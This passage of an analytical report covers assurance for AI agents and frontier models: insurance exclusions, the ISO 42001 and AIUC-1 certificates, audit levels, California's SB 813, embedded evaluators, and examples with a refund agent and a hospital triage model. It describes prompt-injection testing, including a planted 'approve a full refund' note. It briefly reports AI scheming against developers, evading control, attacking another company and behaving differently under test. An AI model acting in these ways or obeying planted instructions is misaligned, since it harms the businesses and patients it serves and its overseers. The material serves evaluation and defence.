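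Insurers are also beginning to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. One version excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims, while another excludes only advertising claims. The US insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It removes cover for claims connected with any actual or alleged use of AI.

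The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer exclusions for AI-related losses. AIG said it had no plans to use them at that time. Approval only lets an insurer add an exclusion to its policies, and there appears to be no public count of how many policies now contain one. A buyer has to read its own renewal documents to find out whether its coverage is affected.

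Insurers face the same problem as suppliers, because one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once. Some still sell specific cover for AI errors, in a few cases tied to a certificate for AI agents. The wording of a buyer's policy can matter more than having one. If the distributor had cover for its own losses from AI errors, with a $3 million limit and no deductible, it would bear $1.4 million of the $4.4 million loss. It would bear the full amount if an exclusion had removed that cover at the last renewal.

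## AIUC-1 and ISO 42001: certificates for AI agents and AI management

Standard contracts leave customers with most of the cost of an AI agent's mistakes, so buyers have good reason to seek evidence about an agent before they sign. Two newer badges offer some of that evidence. ISO 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and an organisation earns the certificate by showing an outside body that it has suitable policies and routines. AIUC-1 is a private standard from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), and certification involves testing a particular agent by trying to make it misbehave.

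The accounting firm KPMG holds both certificates. KPMG (2025) announced in November 2025 that its US firm had earned ISO 42001 certification, which concerns how the firm manages AI. The US firm's AIUC-1 certificate followed in August 2026 and covers a single product, an agent platform called aIQ Capture. KPMG's Indian firm has an ISO 42001 certificate for its offices in Gurugram and Noida, according to AI Spectrum India's *KPMG in India receives ISO 42001 certification for Artificial Intelligence Management*. A client of the Gurugram office can tell from this certificate that the office has a system for managing AI, but not which agents it uses or how often they make mistakes.

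### What assessors examine

| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | An organisation's management of AI | A particular agent or product |
| Main evidence | Documents, records and interviews | Documents and records, plus attacks on the running agent |
| Who approves the assessors | Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the US | AIUC |
| Renewal | Every three years, with yearly visits in between | Every 12 months, with technical tests at least every three months |

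An ISO 42001 audit works much like an ISO 27001 audit. The organisation chooses the scope of the audit, and the auditor checks that the organisation assesses the risks of its AI systems, considers their effects on people and assigns responsibility for them. For example, the auditor might pick three chatbot projects and confirm that somebody assessed the possible harm to customers before each launch, but would not have to test the chatbots themselves.

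Several frontier developers hold ISO 42001 certificates, but the scopes differ. Anthropic lists its certificate for its commercial products, so a company should not assume that it covers employees who use Claude through personal accounts. Microsoft has announced certification for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Google for Google Cloud. It is unclear from OpenAI's list of product badges whether OpenAI also holds one.

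AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas: security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes an assessment that usually takes four to eight weeks. The supplier first chooses which agent to certify, then AIUC's team looks for gaps in the agent's safeguards and helps to fix them. Next, AIUC attacks the agent to see whether it invents answers, leaks data or misuses the programs it can operate. These attacks include prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text that the agent reads. Finally, an outside auditor, such as Schellman, reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

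These tests are much closer to what a buyer wants to know than anything in a SOC 2 report. But Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data flows are in scope. He also warns that suppliers can meet some of the safety and society requirements with documents alone.

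Neither certificate normally covers what the buyer adds:

- data, such as a help page that still describes last year's refund policy
- prompts, such as an instruction to "keep the customer happy" that makes the agent too generous
- permissions, such as a login that lets the agent change any customer's order
- staff, such as a night shift that nobody has taught to switch the agent off

In its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, AIUC argued that testing only the underlying model cannot show whether a bank has properly controlled the agent it built with that model. It said the assessment should also include the bank's own prompts, data sources, permissions and approval steps. By the same reasoning, a certificate for a supplier's standard product is incomplete evidence about the version a buyer runs.

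The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, gives buyers similar advice. Its *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* tell auditors to confirm that a customer does not rely solely on its provider's audits and to look at how the customer has configured the service. The companion *Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* suggest that customers read the provider's report or certificate for gaps relevant to their own use.

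### From launch to the AICPA partnership

AIUC launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compared AIUC-1 to SOC 2, which had given startups a way to signal that they could be trusted (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). By the time Schellman became the first authorised auditor in early 2026, more than 60 corporate security leaders had joined the group that helps shape the standard. By August, the group had more than 250 members.

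AIUC revises the standard every quarter. This helps it keep up with new attacks, but two agents certified ten months apart may have met different requirements. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide from a company that sells a certified customer-service agent, therefore advises buyers to check which version the auditor used. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly test results too, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

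The best-publicised certification so far came on August 27, 2026. KPMG (2026) announced that aIQ Capture had gone through more than 900 technical tests, including some for invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection. A KPMG representative quoted by CFO Dive said the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities.

This is useful evidence, but 900 tests can't rule out rare failures. Suppose the tests had been a random sample of normal use and none had found a serious failure. The highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, would be

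1 − 0.05^(1/900) ≈ 0.33%

At that rate, an agent that handles 100,000 requests a year would have about 330 serious failures. The tests were deliberate attacks, so the rate in normal use may be far lower. But the testers divided the 900 tests among several kinds of failure, so the upper limit for each kind is higher. If 150 of the tests were prompt injections, the same formula gives a limit of about 2% for that kind of attack.

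The number of tests is also a poor basis for comparing suppliers. CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026) describes certification as involving "thousands of adversarial scenarios", whereas KPMG reported about 900 tests. The two may have counted differently. A buyer learns more from a list of what the testers tried and which tools the agent had during testing.

Other holders include the legal AI company Harvey and the coding companies Cursor and Lovable. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reported on November 18 that BlackLine, which sells software for finance departments, had also been certified. According to DeepDelver, Lovable's SOC 2 report contained Delve's stock sentences about safeguards. Faking an agent's responses to attacks run by somebody else is much harder than copying a description of safeguards from a template.

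In October 2026 AIUC partnered with the AICPA, the accountants' body behind SOC 2. The two organisations described their joint certification as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accountants, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The Journal of Accountancy reports that the certification is in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027.

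A joint assessment could spare suppliers and buyers some duplicate work. SOC 2 covers how the supplier protects its systems, and AIUC-1 covers how the agent behaves. The AICPA's name will also make the certificate more familiar to purchasing departments, which could have both benefits and drawbacks. Calling the certificate "comprehensive" is risky because it covers only the supplier's side, and a buyer might think there is nothing left to check. The joint scheme would also inherit SOC 2's problems with hurried or copied audits unless it supervises its auditors more closely.

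The accounting profession has its own interest in the scheme. *A new frontier*, in the Journal of Accountancy, had already argued that accountants have the credibility and skills to address AI's "trust problem". Accountants have experience in collecting evidence and staying independent of clients, but whether an agent can resist prompt injection is a technical question, and AIUC-1 relies mostly on AIUC's own tests to answer it.

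### One company in several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. For ISO 42001, different organisations do these jobs: ISO publishes the standard, a certification body carries out the audit, and an accreditation body supervises the certification body. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported one such accreditation in July.

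Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this concentration of roles creates conflicts of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings were often too generous. Early in the assessment, AIUC also helps the supplier fix its gaps and then tests whether the agent is good enough, so it is partly judging its own advice.

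AIUC replies that the insurance gives it a reason to be strict, because if it certifies and insures a dangerous agent, it has to pay when the agent causes a loss. Kvist also told Goldman that insurers can require safeguards and charge less for safer agents, just as car insurers reward airbags. He pointed out that insurers' crash-test standards had shaped the modern car industry.

The argument has some force, because few assessors have a comparable stake in their clients' losses. Trustwave, for example, had capped its liability to Heartland at its fees. But the incentive depends on how much of the insured loss AIUC itself bears. Goldman wrote that AIUC was working with insurance partners, which may carry much of the risk.

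Suppose AIUC earns $40,000 from certifying an agent it should have rejected, and the agent's defects add $100,000 to expected insurance claims (both figures are invented). If AIUC bears all the claims, it loses $60,000. If its partners bear 90%, AIUC's share of the claims is $10,000 and it gains $30,000. The partners would then need to check AIUC's work themselves. If the supplier buys no insurance, AIUC has no claims to pay and loses only some reputation.

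Even an insurer that bears every claim has little reason to worry about losses its policy excludes, which may include a buyer's lost customers. It can also charge a higher premium for a risky agent instead of refusing a certificate, and a buyer who sees only the badge would not know about the premium.

The outside auditors provide some protection. Schellman says that it only assesses companies and does not advise them. Competition among auditors is also growing, since Sensiba (2026) announced its own full accreditation in November. But as with SOC 2, competition could reward leniency as well as quality. The auditors also depend on AIUC for their accreditation, which might make them reluctant to criticise its tests.

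When KPMG announced its certificate, it also said it would join the group that helps shape the standard. In the same announcement, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of a "broader assurance relationship". A company that has advertised its certificate has less reason to want harder tests, though it is not improper for a large user to help improve a standard.

None of this is evidence that AIUC has passed an agent it should have failed. AIUC could answer much of the criticism by publishing how many agents fail their first tests and how often insured agents cause losses after passing.

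### Can the deployer claim on the insurance?

Kvist told Goldman that the insurance could cover, for example, a sales agent that exposes customers' personal data, or a finance assistant that invents a policy or gets tax information wrong. Goldman wrote that the policies cover "customers and vendors", which suggests that deployers can be insured as well as suppliers. It is unclear from this whether a deployer can claim under its supplier's policy or has to buy its own.

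The difference could be large. A supplier's liability policy normally pays only what the supplier legally owes, which its contract may have reduced to very little. Suppose an agent pays $300,000 in refunds to fraudsters, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to the $60,000 the deployer paid in fees over the past year. The policies below are illustrative.

| Insurance | Deployer receives |
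|---|---|
| Supplier's liability policy; supplier broke no promise | $0 |
| Supplier's liability policy; supplier is liable up to its cap | $60,000 |
| Deployer's own policy, which covers only claims by other people | $0 |
| Deployer's own policy, which covers its own losses above a $50,000 deductible | $250,000 |

A buyer who hears that an agent is "certified and insured" should ask for the policy wording to check who is insured and whether the policy covers the buyer's own losses. A certified agent may have no insurance, because the certificate makes its supplier eligible for the insurance but doesn't require the supplier to buy it. The buyer should also check its own existing policies, because some insurers have begun to exclude losses from AI.

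### How buyers respond

Suppliers and auditors hope that AIUC-1 will speed up purchasing. Fin tells other suppliers of customer-service software that the certificate can "reduce friction in enterprise sales cycles", and Schellman, announcing its accreditation, complained that bespoke risk assessments slow procurement. Both describe the certificate displacing buyers' own checks, which may well be efficient for questions that every buyer asks. Fin also tells buyers to read the report instead of relying on the badge, and to do their own risk assessment.

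There is little evidence yet about what buyers do in practice. Jaeger (2026), in *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails*, reported a Compliance Week survey in which only 38% of organisations tracked how their suppliers and other third parties used or governed AI. More than half used AI in their own checks of third parties.

The other organisations may never have tracked suppliers' AI, so the 38% figure is not evidence that badges made buyers careless. One company might test each agent while another files an ISO 42001 certificate, and both could truthfully say they track suppliers' AI.

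Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about labels on AI systems. The labels raised people's trust and their willingness to use AI, particularly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, labels could ease worries about privacy but helped less with worries about the AI's performance.

The participants were ordinary users, not procurement staff. The results also don't establish that the extra trust was well placed. To test that, researchers would have to compare people's trust with the AI's actual quality. They could give buyers several agents with known error rates, label some of them, and record how many test questions the buyers ask before choosing. If buyers ask fewer questions about labelled agents, the label does harm if they also choose bad agents more often, but saves them work if they choose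 just as well.

In one experiment on web seals, a seal stopped people from heeding a privacy warning. A purchasing manager who sees a safety certificate next to a warning that an agent "may make mistakes" might disregard the warning too, but this would need to be tested.

### A certified agent gets access to refunds

Suppose an online furniture shop buys a customer-service agent with an AIUC-1 certificate. The version that AIUC tested could answer questions, look up orders and pass a conversation to a person. The shop then connects the agent to its refund system, so the agent can now pay out money.

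AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board uses a similar example, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The relevant AIUC-1 controls let the agent use only approved tools, limit how often or how much it can pay, and keep a record of each action. An independent tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control in this example, so the shop's certified agent might not ask a person before it pays.

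The table assumes that the supplier's report covers the same model version and the same basic instructions that the shop uses.

| Test | Does the result carry over? | What the shop still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's incident plan and staff access | Yes | Read the results and check the dates |
| Offensive or dangerous answers | Mostly | Try a few examples if it has changed the agent's instructions |
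| Invented answers | Partly | Repeat with its own refund policy and products |
| Prompt injection | Partly | Repeat with the refund tool connected |
| Leaks between customers | Partly | Repeat with its own order database |
| Unauthorised actions | No, for refunds | Test every action the refund login allows |
| Handover to a person | No | Test with its own staff, including at night |

Prompt injection is the easiest row to misjudge. If the supplier's tests found that the agent resisted 98% of attacks, that figure might still be roughly right, but a successful attack can now trigger a payment. Before the connection, it produced only a silly answer. The shop has also given the agent new text to read, such as delivery notes, where a fraudster could hide an instruction.

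The shop can run most of the missing tests on a copy of its refund system with no real money in it:

- ask for refunds on orders that are too old, already refunded or belong to someone else
- write "approve a full refund" in a delivery note and see whether the agent obeys
- ask for slightly more than the agent's limit, then for the same sum in two parts
- interrupt the connection during a refund and check whether the agent pays twice
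- tell staff to stop the agent and time how long it takes them

If the supplier's auditor had tested the agent with a refund tool, the shop could skip some of the general attack tests. It would still have to test its own limits, policy and login, because a tool that worked safely in the supplier's test might have much wider permissions at the shop.

The tests are probably worth the money. Suppose there is a 10% chance that fraudsters can trick the connected agent, the tests would catch the problem 70% of the time, and a trick shared online could lead to 1,500 false refunds of $200 each, or $300,000. By the decision rule from the first section, the tests save an average of

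0.10 × 0.70 × $300,000 = $21,000

so they are worth doing if they cost $6,000. The certificate might justify a lower figure than 10%, but the break-even point is about 2.9%, and AIUC never tested this agent with this refund system.

A spending limit could achieve even more. If the refund system stops the agent after $5,000 a day and staff notice the fraud within two days, the shop can lose at most $10,000. The tests would then save only $700 on average, and the shop could reasonably run just the cheapest ones. The first test should check whether the limit works. The refund system has to enforce the limit, because a fraudster can try to talk the agent into ignoring a limit that exists only in its instructions.

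The shop also has to decide when to test again. AIUC's submission lists changes that should prompt a new assessment, including a new model version, different instructions, another data source, and a higher transaction limit. The supplier will notice a new model version, but only the shop will know if someone raises the refund limit before the January sales. The supplier's quarterly tests won't catch that change because they cover the certified version of the agent, not the shop's refund system.

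## Frontier-model certification and the risk left to deployers

An AIUC-1 certificate covers one agent, but many agents run on frontier models. These are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a few developers supply them. There appears to be no certificate designed for them yet. Researchers have proposed graded audits of the developers, California has passed a law on designating auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work on site. If this work leads to a certificate, a hospital or bank will see it when choosing a model and may take it as evidence about its own use of the model.

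### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors with access to confidential information verify developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would also compare each developer's practices with its own policies, the law and good practice in the industry. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm even if the developer uses it only internally. The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

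- deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as errors that harm users
- information security, including theft of a model or of users' data
- social effects, such as addiction to AI

Not all audits would be equally thorough, so each would have an AI Assurance Level (AAL), which expresses how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can conclude | Status |
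|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Whether claims about a particular system hold up, if the information the developer supplied is right | The best current practice, and the proposed starting point for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more confidential evidence and less reliance on its word | Proposed near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The same across all relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
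| AAL-4 | That the developer has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues judge that the top two levels are beyond current technology and organisation, and call for research and pilots to make them practical and affordable. An auditor can check a reported safety result by rerunning the test, but ruling out deception is much harder. To establish that the developer has no hidden, unsafe model, the auditor would have to account for what all of the developer's computers have been doing, without exposing its trade secrets. Even at AAL-3, the auditor could take fewer of the developer's records on trust and would need another way to verify the rest.

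Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on site, or that an AI could summarise it for them. But somebody would have to check the summary, because it might leave out important evidence.

The co-authors include staff of METR, AIUC and other organisations that could gain work or influence from such audits, so their view that audits are urgently needed should be treated with some caution. They do acknowledge that payment by the audited company threatens an auditor's independence, and they want researchers to explore alternatives.

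### Findings that expire

An ISO 27001 certificate lasts three years, but Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that each finding state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true.

An auditor might find that a chatbot almost never gives instructions for making a nerve agent when a particular model runs behind a particular filter. If the developer replaces the filter in March, the finding lapses then, even if the next audit is due in December. A finding about how the company's board makes safety decisions could last much longer. The auditor would therefore review slow-changing matters periodically, investigate after a new release or serious incident, and monitor the model's behaviour automatically in between.

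Letting an audit finding lapse when the model changes suits AI better than a fixed expiry date, but it works only if buyers hear about the lapse. A developer that changes its model every two weeks might send 26 notices a year, and a buyer who finds most of the changes harmless may stop reading the notices. The developer's auditor also can't see changes on the buyer's side. If a bank rewrites the instructions it gives the model, no finding will lapse, although the model may now behave differently.

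### California's SB 813

As it stood in March 2025, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let California's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over injury or property damage could have used a model's certificate as an affirmative defence, and won even if the model had caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described this more loosely as civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the defence did not apply to intentional misconduct.

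A later version replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Both versions were safe harbours, but the presumption protected developers less. The Reason Foundation's *California's Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the certification plan as a way to manage risk without heavy regulation, but urged lawmakers not to set expectations too early about who should certify.

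Lawmakers removed both protections before passing the bill. The Assembly approved it 67 to 6 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and it became law on September 9. MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026) calls it a first-in-the-nation framework, and no other state appears to have enacted a law protecting certified frontier developers from injury claims.

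The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until January 1, 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the agency recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. An auditor may accept a normal fee from the developer, but the fee must not depend on the result. The agency will set procedures for suspending auditors over conflicts of interest or false statements. No developer or deployer has to hire such an auditor, and the agency must publish a notice that its criteria are not a state endorsement of any AI system.

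Lawmakers also narrowed what an audit under the law examines. An earlier draft defined an audit as a check on whether an AI system met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. Under the final definition, the auditor assesses the internal controls and processes needed to comply with state law, which is closer to a SOC 2 audit than to a test of the model.

In a lawsuit over harm from AI, an audit that followed a recognised standard is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can present the audit to a jury as evidence of care, and the other side can show that it missed the problem. The rule also covers harm from modifying or using a model, so a deployer could presumably rely on an audit too. The law does not make anyone liable merely for failing to meet a standard.

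Some proposals use "safe harbour" in a different sense. Brundage and colleagues want to protect auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith, provided that auditors follow established best practices and the protection does not create "a liability gap". Their proposal would not stop an injured patient from suing a certified developer.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 several developers pledged under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun to receive "employee-like access". The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders study the evidence and publish their conclusions.

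Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove certain kinds of information. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customers' data, confidential legal advice and details of model design as examples. METR can tell readers whether it thinks a removal was justified.

METR published its first assessment under this arrangement on November 5, after eleven weeks at the company and about fifteen interviews with staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at around twice their earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely largely on METR's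 judgement, but they at least know how much evidence is missing.

OpenAI followed on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors:

- METR, which tests for failures in the company's alignment and monitoring
- Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers
- Transluce, a nonprofit that will review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception
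- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models

The table compares three of the arrangements. The details come from Anthropic, Сизов, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
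|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected tests; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Limits on publishing | Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only internally |

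Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the company has not kept chief executive Sam Altman's promise to give evaluators employee-level access. He is clearly right about at least Transluce, which describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and OpenAI's independent safety committee will receive the complete findings.

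The evaluators also differ in how they are funded. Anthropic does not pay METR, and Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI except computing power, equipment and workspace. But Anthropic does pay the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*), although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Critics of Anthropic's programme see possible conflicts of interest, point to similar problems in the auditing industry and want stronger government regulation, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026).

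None of this is certification. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. No accreditation body has approved the evaluators for this work, and they don't issue a pass or fail. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Still, a salesperson could tell a hospital that METR had independently evaluated the company behind the model, and a buyer who doesn't ask what METR evaluated could easily take that as an assurance badge.

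### The risk-shift argument

Critics of certification could argue that it would leave deployers with risks they don't know about. The argument needs four premises:

1. The certificate covers the developer's practices and severe risks, but not how a deployer uses the model.
2. Buyers think it covers more than that.
3. Contracts or the law leave the loss with the deployer.
4. The deployer does not know this.

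The evidence for the first premise is good, at least for current work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against those companies' wishes. Apollo Research is looking for similar behaviour at OpenAI. The March 2025 version of SB 813 listed cyberattacks, biological weapons and a model's escape from its developer's control among the risks that certifiers would address.

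Future certificates could be broader. Brundage and colleagues mention false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent, and the audits they propose would cover ordinary errors that harm users. The same version of SB 813 allowed certification of applications as well as models, so a certifier could have examined a finished product for hospitals, but it could not have tested the product with every hospital's settings, staff and patients.

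Evaluators also have a good reason to concentrate on the developer. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught an incident in which an OpenAI model attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A certificate that ignored the developer's internal practices would miss such dangers, so a narrow focus on the developer is a flaw only if buyers misunderstand it.

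Nobody appears to have tested the second premise on buyers of frontier models. The closest evidence comes from older badges. Many consumers overestimated what the WebTrust seal covered, and DeepDelver described large customers that accepted a SOC 2 report without reading it. Many buyers in the Cyber Essentials evaluation, however, checked certified suppliers as thoroughly as other suppliers. The premise is probably true of some buyers, but nobody knows how many.

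The third premise has the strongest support, because standard contracts leave deployers with most of the cost of a wrong answer and deployers have legal duties they cannot pass on. Anthropic wrote in its Accenture announcement that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility", which is a statement about accountability, not a commitment to pay for a customer's losses. Deployers do not bear every loss, because some customers negotiate better terms and some injured people can sue the developer directly.

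The fourth premise is the weakest. There appears to be no survey that asks deployers who would pay if their model made an expensive mistake, and the contracts are evidence against the premise. A company whose lawyers have read that the service comes "as is" almost certainly knows that it carries most of the risk. The premise could be true of smaller companies that accept terms online without reading them. In a large company, the lawyer who negotiated the liability cap may know who pays, while the manager who decides how much to test the model may never have seen the contract. A researcher could ask both of them who would pay, before and after showing them a certificate.

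Buyers can make a harmful mistake even if the fourth premise is false. A company may know that it would bear the whole loss and still skip a test because it thinks the certificate makes the loss unlikely. In the first section's decision rule, the second premise concerns the chance of a defect, p, and the fourth concerns the buyer's loss, L. A buyer who underestimates either one will check too little.

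### A hospital buys a certified model

Certification could affect a deployer's losses in three ways. The deployer might overlook losses it already bore, a safe harbour might move new losses onto it, or the certification process might improve the model and reduce everyone's losses. Only the safe harbour changes who pays, but talk of certification "shifting risk" can easily confuse the three.

Consider a hospital that buys a certified model for its emergency department. A nurse asks each arriving patient about their symptoms and medicines, and the model turns the conversation into a triage note, which helps staff decide who needs a doctor first. The nurse reads the note and corrects any mistakes. The department sees 50,000 patients a year. Suppose the model leaves out something vital, such as a blood-thinning drug, in one note in 1,000. Nurses catch 90% of these errors, one in ten of the rest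 harms a patient, and each injury costs $1 million (all the figures in this example are invented). The expected loss per year is

50,000 × 0.001 × 0.10 × 0.10 × $1,000,000 = $500,000

Suppose also that the hospital ends up paying 80% of this and the developer, which patients can sue directly, pays 20%.

| Situation | Total loss | Hospital pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | $500,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
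| Certificate makes nurses less careful, so they catch 80% of errors | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Certificate comes with a safe harbour | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Certification halves the model's errors | $250,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 |
| All three together | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |

The hospital bears its $400,000 share of the loss with or without a certificate. If managers overlook that share because the model is certified, they may set aside too little money, but the loss grows only if they or the nurses also check less. In the second row, nurses miss 20% of errors instead of 10%, which doubles the total loss.

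Managers could make a similar mistake before they buy. Suppose the hospital can test the model on 2,000 recorded conversations for $60,000. There is a 10% chance that the model has a fault specific to this department, such as confusing two drug names when the room is noisy. The test would catch the fault 80% of the time, and the fault would cost the hospital $1 million. The test saves an average of

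0.10 × 0.80 × $1,000,000 = $80,000

so it is worth doing. If managers assume that the certificate lowers the chance of such a fault to 2%, the saving appears to be only $16,000. If they instead assume that the developer would pay 90% of the loss, it appears to be $8,000. Either mistake leads them to cancel a worthwhile test. The developer's auditors never listened to this department, so the certificate gives managers little reason to lower the 10%.

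A safe harbour can shift losses to the public as well as to deployers. In the third row of the table, patients can no longer recover anything from the developer, and the hospital is assumed to pay the developer's share as well. This could happen if the hospital was also at fault and the law let patients claim the full amount from it. If the hospital had taken proper care, patients might have to bear the $100,000 themselves.

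SB 813 as enacted does not directly cause such a shift, because an audit is only one piece of evidence, but an audit could still have a small effect. If a good audit report persuaded juries to cut the developer's average share from 20% to 18%, the hospital or its patients would bear another $10,000 a year. The affirmative defence in the March 2025 version would have removed the developer's share entirely in cases like this, unless there was intentional misconduct.

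**Losses that certification prevents.** In the fourth row, everyone gains. The benefit could be large because an improvement to the model reaches every customer. If 1,000 hospitals of this size used the model, halving its errors would prevent $250 million in losses a year, far more than any single hospital could prevent with its own tests.

It is uncertain whether certification would improve triage notes. An audit that finds a gap in the developer's defences against cyberattacks may make the world much safer without reducing how often the notes omit a medicine. The hospital would benefit directly only if auditors also examined the model's reliability and the developer then fixed the problems they found. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cautions that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

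The last row of the table combines all three effects. The model makes half as many errors, but the nurses miss twice as large a share of them, so patients are no safer. The hospital pays $100,000 more than it did without a certificate, because the developer now pays nothing. Under the safe harbour, the model's errors would have to fall by 60% for the hospital to break even if the nurses become less careful, but by only 20% if they stay as careful as they were.

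If the developer releases a new version in the third month, any finding that assumed the old version will no longer apply, and the hospital's position would be harder to judge. The hospital's own test results may also be out of date, and the nurses would be the main protection until somebody tests the new version.

### What deployers can check for themselves

Supporters of certification can reply, largely correctly, that deployers have no way to audit a frontier model. The hospital can't inspect the training data, interview the researchers or watch how agents behave inside Anthropic, and the developer could not admit a team from each of 1,000 hospitals. The hospital was never going to make these checks, so a certificate does not displace them, and even an AAL-1 audit is a gain for the risks those checks would address.

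But the reply does not apply to the triage notes. The hospital has the recordings, the patients' records and nurses who know what a good note looks like, so it can test the notes better than METR could. The two kinds of checking complement each other. For instance, if an evaluator found that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the hospital could give more weight to errors in real use than to its trial results.

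Graded levels may also inform buyers better than no audit would. Without an audit, a hospital might choose a model by its brand or its score on a general benchmark. A buyer who sees a label such as AAL-1 can at least tell that the auditor relied heavily on the developer's information. The larger time savings for Cyber Essentials Plus suggest that some buyers notice how thorough an assessment was.

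Buyers may mistake the level for a safety score. Suppose one developer's AAL-2 audit found serious unsolved problems, while another's AAL-1 audit found only minor ones. The first developer's model isn't necessarily safer, even though its audit level is higher. Brundage and colleagues want each report to state its scope, level, conclusions and reasoning, which would prevent this mistake if buyers read the report. They would also let developers and auditors give outsiders a shortened or redacted version, while the full report goes to the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators. The hospital might therefore learn that a problem exists but not whether it affects medical notes.

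Large buyers can also reply that their own experts will not mistake a narrow certificate for a general guarantee. The UK breaches survey found that they do check more. A large hospital group may have lawyers to read the contract, data scientists to design the test and enough spending power to ask the developer questions.

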